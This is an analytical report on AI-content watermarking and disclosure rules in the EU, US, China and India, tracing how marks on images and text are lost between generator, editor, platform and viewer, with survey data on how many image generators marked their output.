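The Pennsylvania bill comes from a survey by Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*. They collected 49 official documents published in the United States and the EU between January 2022 and early January 2025. Of these, 43 were bills or laws, and seven had been enacted, including California's original Act and the EU's AI Act. Two researchers coded the documents by theme, with close agreement. The survey leaves out China and India and predates California's later amendments.

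Of the 43 texts, 35 set at least one requirement for how a disclosure must look or work. Fábrega and colleagues group these requirements into four kinds:

| Kind | What it governs | Example | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | How a perceptible label appears | Font size, position, share of the image | 24 of the 28 texts that require such a label |
| Informational | What the disclosure says | The identity of the AI tool | 29 texts |
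| Operational | How detection works | A tool that people can reach through a website | 2 of the 14 texts that require a hidden disclosure |
| Performance | How well the mark works | "permanent or unable to be easily removed" | 10 texts, all about robustness |

Lawmakers wrote many rules about visible features but very few about the properties an engineer would need to measure. Twelve of the 14 texts on hidden disclosures didn't mention a detection process, so a mark that nobody could find might technically have complied. The survey found that robustness was the only performance property in any text. That seems slightly too harsh, since Article 50(2) is in the sample and also requires reliability, but none of the texts gave a number for either property.

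Some of the requirements can't be met if read literally. Every text that made providers responsible set broad requirements for their systems' outputs, but some outputs can't carry a watermark. Fábrega and colleagues give the example of a model asked for a single vowel. Its answer has only five possible values, so it can carry at most 2.3 bits of information, while recording the minute within a year takes about 19 bits. A model asked for the first sentence of *Moby-Dick* has only one correct answer, so it has no choice of wording that could carry a mark.

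The researchers see a similar problem in requirements that a mark be as robust "as technically feasible". A visible mark is most robust when it covers the whole picture, which makes the picture useless. One image watermark may also survive cropping but not compression, and another may do the reverse, so neither is simply more robust. The researchers accept that courts probably wouldn't enforce such readings, but a company still can't tell from the law which of the two watermarks to buy.

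Their objection is less convincing for California. They warn that a text watermark may hold only a few bits, too few for the provider's name, the system's version and the time of creation. California's duty doesn't cover text, and the link to a website means the mark can be short.

The survey also found seven texts that would have banned removing disclosures. Only one, from Ohio, limited the ban to people who meant to conceal that AI had made the content. Without such a limit, the ban could cover someone who accidentally removes a disclosure by compressing a picture, or researchers who remove watermarks to test how easily they come off. China's ban applies only to people who act "maliciously", which should protect accidental removal but protects researchers less clearly.

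### Which parts should have numbers

The table sets the rules against the five parts of a testable specification.

| Part | China, visible label | China, hidden label | California, hidden disclosure | India, visible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | People can see that AI was involved | Software can read the origin | Software can read the origin, and removal is very difficult | People notice the label |
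| Metric | Character height, seconds on screen | Entries present in the field | Items present; none for removal | None since the ministry dropped the area rule |
| Test conditions | The published image, or video at normal speed | The file's metadata | None for removal | None |
| Threshold | 5% of the shortest side, 2 seconds | All required entries | All five items; "extraordinarily difficult" | "Prominent" |
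| Judge | Regulators | Platforms and regulators | Courts | Government and courts |

If a rule has all five parts, a small company can check its own product in an afternoon, and a competitor or journalist can check it too. Under the EU's Code, the company first has to design its own benchmark.

However, a provider can satisfy fixed rules without informing anyone, because the rules don't test whether the audience understands the label. Under the Chinese standard, a provider can label audio with four beeps in a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI" but which most listeners won't recognise. Unlike the EU's Code, the standard doesn't require anyone to explain the tone. A two-second label satisfies the Chinese rule for a ten-minute video, although it is on screen for only 0.3 per cent of the time and anyone who starts watching later will miss it.

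Some fixed rules also go out of date faster than others. A minimum text height can stay in force for a long time because people's eyesight won't change much in ten years, but a figure for watermark survival could be out of date within months of a new removal tool. In the findings of SB 1000, Californian lawmakers call for legislation that is "adaptive and technologically agnostic" because the technology is still developing. This is a good argument against naming a watermark in a statute, but a weak one against setting any pass mark, since a regulator can revise a technical standard without a new law. China already puts the duties in the measures and the numbers in the standard.

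The sensible approach is to fix in law the size and duration of visible labels, the metadata entries and the features of a detector, and to put error rates and survival rates in a standard with a review date. None of the four jurisdictions has set those rates in such a standard. China makes watermarks optional, California requires disclosures to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", India requires hidden information only as far as is feasible, and the EU lets each signatory define its intended performance.

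Fixed rules can also conflict across borders. A provider can put China's metadata field, California's five items and the EU's two layers in the same picture, because none of them excludes the others. Visible labels are harder to reuse. A deployer in the EU may label a deep fake with the letters "AI" alone, but a label on a picture in China must also say that the content was generated or synthesised. The wording China requires would be better to use everywhere, since participants in the European Commission's icon tests found labels with an added word clearer.

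## Content that stays unmarked although providers follow the rules

Even if it is specified precisely, Article 50(2) binds only the provider of an AI system that generated or substantially altered an image. Several companies and people may handle the image before it reaches a viewer. The examples below, an image and a paragraph of text, show where a mark can be lost.

Suppose a man generates a realistic picture that shows a motorway bridge as collapsed when it is still standing. He retouches the picture and posts it on a social network, where a commuter sees it.

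### The image: from the model to the app

Someone who wants unmarked content could start with an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download them and run the model at home. Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to AI systems, which are models with further components such as a user interface. In the Guidelines, the European Commission only encourages model developers to build in marking, so a developer that publishes only weights has no duty to do so. A developer that publishes a complete system does have to build in marking, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source software doesn't extend to Article 50.

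However, the developer can't make the mark stay. If the published software adds the watermark in a separate step, a user can delete that step. Signatories of the European Commission's Code normally have to prohibit the removal of metadata marks in their terms of use, but for open-source releases a note in the documentation is enough. The man who deletes the step breaches no duty under Article 50, because he isn't the provider of the published system and the Act's deployer duties don't apply to purely personal use. If he built the whole system around a bare model, he might count as its provider, because the exemption for private users covers only deployers, but an authority would be unlikely to pursue him.

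A watermark that the model itself produces would be harder to switch off. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) favour this approach in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* because so few developers supply the market. When an image generator they examined named an outside model, that model almost always came from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. The Code encourages model developers to watermark at this level but doesn't require it.

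The man could also use a phone app from a small company that pays for access to a larger company's model. The small company is the provider, so it is responsible for marking even if it has less expertise and relies on the larger company's watermark. If the model doesn't supply a watermark, the small company has to add one after generation. An unmarked picture from this app is therefore usually a breach by the small company, although the larger company may have followed every rule that applies to it.

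Sometimes it isn't clear who the provider is. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lets visitors generate images in a small window on a model's page. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that Hugging Face supplies this interface but doesn't control the model. They tested five of these windows and found no mark in any of the images.

A company that offers its app in the EU has the same duties wherever it is based, and the Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. The marking duty does not apply if that use is merely incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised. If a Brazilian generates the bridge picture with an app available only in Brazil, and the picture then spreads to Europe, the app's provider had no duty to mark it. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) lists this limit among the significant changes from the May draft of the Guidelines. The European Commission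 adds that authorities may still consider such output non-compliant, but it is hard to see what they could do about a picture that nobody had a duty to mark.

### The image: from the editor to the commuter

Next, the man crops the picture, brightens it and removes some noise with an AI photo editor. These are minor changes, so the editor doesn't have to add a mark of its own. If the editor's provider has signed the Code, it must make its best efforts to keep metadata marks already in the file, as far as its software can recognise them under open standards.

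That measure covers only metadata, so AI noise removal could weaken another company's watermark without anyone breaking the rules. The editing is exempt, and the image generator's provider only had to make its watermark survive noise removal as far as technically feasible. Editing software that uses no AI is outside the Act and may save the picture without its metadata.

If the man had used AI to insert ambulances, the editor would have had to mark the result. A heavily edited picture can therefore be better marked than a lightly edited one.

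A company that posts a deep fake picture has to label it visibly, but the European Commission says this duty does not cover individuals who share deep fakes on social media in a personal capacity. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional and has to label them.

The social network re-encodes the picture and drops its metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues write that platforms often do this automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy, though they didn't measure how often. A platform that merely distributes other people's content is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system that made it. The European Commission therefore only "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks, and the Code does much the same for signatories that run platforms, such as Google and Meta. From January 2027, California will forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping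 such data.

The Digital Services Act goes somewhat further for very large platforms, which must reduce systemic risks. Its list of possible measures includes prominent markings on deceptive images, whatever tool was used to make them. But platforms can choose other measures, and a platform that labels an image may still discard the file's metadata.

The commuter sees a photograph of a collapsed bridge with no label and no metadata. If the man's tool applied a watermark, it may have survived, but she would have to suspect the picture and then find a detector that can read it.

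### The paragraph: from the chatbot to the newspaper

Suppose a journalist asks a chatbot to describe a town council's decision to close a swimming pool. The answer is 300 tokens long, so a provider that follows the Code has to watermark it. She copies the text out of the chat window, and the copy carries no metadata. She then keeps half of it and writes 750 tokens of her own around it.

The European Commission counts content that mixes human and machine work as synthetic, so the marking duty still covers the machine's share. But the duty falls on the chatbot's provider, which marked its output correctly and has no control over how people edit it. A journalist who dilutes the mark by adding her own sentences doesn't have to restore it.

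The table shows the dilution for the simple one-round watermark used earlier, assuming that the model always chooses between two equally likely words and that the detector uses the cautious cutoff for 1 per cent false positives.

| Text that someone checks | Tokens | Watermarked tokens | Average score | Cutoff | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's answer | 300 | 300 | 0.625 | 0.588 | about 91% |
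| The half she kept | 150 | 150 | 0.625 | 0.624 | about 50% |
| The published article | 900 | 150 | 0.521 | 0.551 | about 4% |

A detector could check the article in six passages of 150 tokens, one of which might match the chatbot's text. But each extra check raises the chance of a false positive, as it does when several detectors are used. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per passage, the detector would wrongly flag about 6 per cent of articles written entirely by people. Detection is harder still when the chatbot's sentences alternate with the journalist's. With SynthID-Text's four-token window, a 20-token chatbot sentence that follows one of the journalist's loses 4 of its 20 scores.

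Translation is a simpler way to lose the mark. The European Commission lists AI-generated translations among the minor changes that need no marking. If the journalist runs the chatbot's paragraph through another company's translation tool, that company does not have to mark the translation, and translating the text will usually destroy the original watermark. The result can lawfully be unmarked even though machines wrote and translated all of it. Some companies mark translations anyway, as Anthropic does with Claude.

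A newspaper would have to label an AI-generated report on a council decision, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. For this exemption, the Commission requires a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. A spelling check isn't enough, and the exemption no longer applies if an AI system substantively rewrites the text after the editor has approved it. The contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy to find.

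If the newspaper meets these conditions, its readers see an ordinary article, and most of them have no text detector to check it with.

### How many image generators marked their output in 2025

Rijsbosch and colleagues measured how common marks were before the duty began. They selected 50 widely used image generators from Google Search, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each, normally one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt asking for a deep fake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's.

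They then read the providers' documentation and any public code, inspected the images' metadata, and ran C2PA's checking tool and the two watermark detectors that were public. They counted a system as marked if they found a mark or its documentation described one.

| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model in its own app, such as ChatGPT | 10 | 8 | 2 |
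| App that uses another company's model through paid access or similar | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App that doesn't disclose its model | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images. Nine systems had visible labels, which they put on every image and not just deep fakes. Five of these nine let users remove the labels, for instance by paying for a subscription, so only four (8 per cent) labelled their deep fakes without such an option.

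The machine-readable marks were also mostly fragile. Eleven of the 19 systems relied on metadata without a detectable watermark. If a platform stripped the metadata, only eight of the 50 systems would still have a watermark in the image, and five of those applied it inconsistently. Gemini was the only system found to use both metadata and a watermark, as the Code now requires.

The results also show how marks get lost when one company builds an app on another company's model. Several apps built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs carried a watermark from an open-source library, although their providers didn't mention it. Many other apps built on the same developers' models had no detectable watermark.

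The researchers counted only 3 of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face as coming from EU providers, but their list of companies includes four EU providers, in France, Spain, Lithuania and Cyprus. Either way, enforcement will depend heavily on companies outside the EU.

These figures were collected before Article 50 applied, so they don't measure compliance with it, and they are probably too low for December 2026. OpenAI, whose images carried only C2PA data in the study, has since added a SynthID watermark. The study could also have missed proprietary watermarks with no public detector, and some images may have lost their metadata when the researchers saved them. The August 2026 test by Indicator and WITNESS examined companies' detectors, so it doesn't update these figures.

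The study found marks on images from 38 per cent of systems, but the share of all AI images with marks was probably well above that, because ChatGPT and Gemini presumably produce far more images than an obscure phone app. The researchers have published their checking tool, so others can repeat the test, and the public detectors that signatories now have to provide would let them look for more watermarks.

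### Are the gaps built into the law?

In March 2026, a few months before the final Code and the Guidelines appeared, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues argued in *Transparency as Architecture* that providers can't meet Article 50(2) by adding marks to finished systems. They studied two uses of AI, automated fact-checking and the generation of synthetic training data, and identified three structural gaps.

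One reading of Article 50(2) requires two marks, one for machines and one that people can see. The European Commission rejects this reading in the Guidelines and limits the duty to machine-readable marks. The wider reading had some basis in Article 50(5), which requires that people receive the information under paragraphs 1 to 4 clearly and no later than first exposure. The Commission answers that the information under paragraph 2 is the detector's result, and that "first exposure" is when someone decides to check the content and opens the detector.

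That reading strains the meaning of "exposure", but requiring a visible mark on every AI-generated picture would be worse, because it would make the separate duty to label deep fakes largely redundant.

| Alleged gap | What the later texts provide | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No common format for text that mixes human and AI contributions | Mixed content needs a mark, but providers don't have to record its full history | Editing can still destroy the mark |
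| "Reliable" doesn't fit models that answer differently each time | Reliability means that marking and detection tell AI output from other content | No maximum error rate |
| No guidance on adapting disclosure to users' expertise | Detection results must be easy to understand, and the Code encourages extra detail for experts only | No required score for understanding |

The most serious of the alleged gaps concerns mixed text. In the fact-checking example, a system gathers evidence and writes a verdict, which a journalist then revises. Schmitt and colleagues are right that the revision can destroy a text watermark, and that existing metadata formats can't record which source supported each sentence or how strongly. They are also right that such a system does more than standard editing, since the Commission requires marks even on AI-generated summaries.

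Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, so a mark need not always survive a journalist's editing. No provision requires a record of each sentence's origin. Once a newspaper has reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it, the law relies on the editor instead of a label. This is defensible for a newspaper with a reputation to lose. It works less well for an anonymous website that claims to review its texts, because outsiders can't easily check whether anyone did.

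A watermark detector can be reliable even when the model's answers vary, so the argument about reliability is mistaken. A chatbot can answer the same question in ten different ways, and a detector can find the watermark in all ten. Variation helps detection, because predictable text carries little of the watermark's signal. The missing error rate is a real problem, but it would exist even if models always gave the same answer.

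Schmitt and colleagues ask for more on users' expertise than Article 50 requires. They discuss methods that explain why a fact-checking system reached its verdict, and they warn that fluent explanations can make people trust a wrong answer. Article 50(2) concerns only whether content came from an AI system, so a provider can comply without explaining any verdict.

Schmitt and colleagues describe a different problem with synthetic training data. If many training images carry the same watermark, a new model may learn the watermark as if it were part of the subject. They suggest that providers offer two versions of a dataset, one with a visible watermark for people and one without the machine-readable marks for training.

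The Guidelines' exclusion of machine-to-machine output removes much of this problem. Systems that serve only scientific research are also outside the Act. But staff often look through the images to sort or annotate them, and it is less clear what applies then. If this counts as exposure, the exclusion no longer applies, and the company would need to rely on the narrow exemption for internal industrial output. Ordinary training photographs may not be technical enough to qualify.

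### What a missing mark tells a viewer

People who know that AI companies must mark their output may conclude that an unmarked picture is a real photograph. How wrong they are depends on two shares. Let p be the share of AI-generated images among all the images someone sees, and m the share of those AI images in which a check finds a mark. If the check never flags a real photograph, then

share of AI images among those without a mark = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 1 − p)

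Suppose 30 per cent of the images are AI-generated:

| AI images with a detectable mark | AI images among the unmarked ones |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 38% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

When few AI-generated images are marked, viewers can infer very little from a missing mark. If 90 per cent were marked, a viewer who concluded that an unmarked image was not AI-generated would be right about 96 times in 100, so trusting unmarked images would start to look reasonable.

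The average marking rate does not show who avoids marking. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are AI fakes intended to deceive, and 8 of these are unmarked because their makers either chose tools that add no marks or removed the marks. Another 290 are harmless AI images, of which 261 carry marks. Of the 737 unmarked images, 8 are deceptive fakes, or 1.1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of all 1,000 images. Removing the marked images would therefore exclude most of the AI images without better protecting the viewer against deception.

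The CISPA and Bochum survey described earlier suggests that people make this inference when only some images carry visible labels. A negative result from an official detector could mislead people more, because it looks like a test result for that particular picture.

Better marking could make the mistake of trusting an unmarked fake more harmful. If nearly all AI images carried marks, people would have good reason to trust unmarked ones, so a fake without a mark, such as the bridge picture, would be more convincing than it is today.
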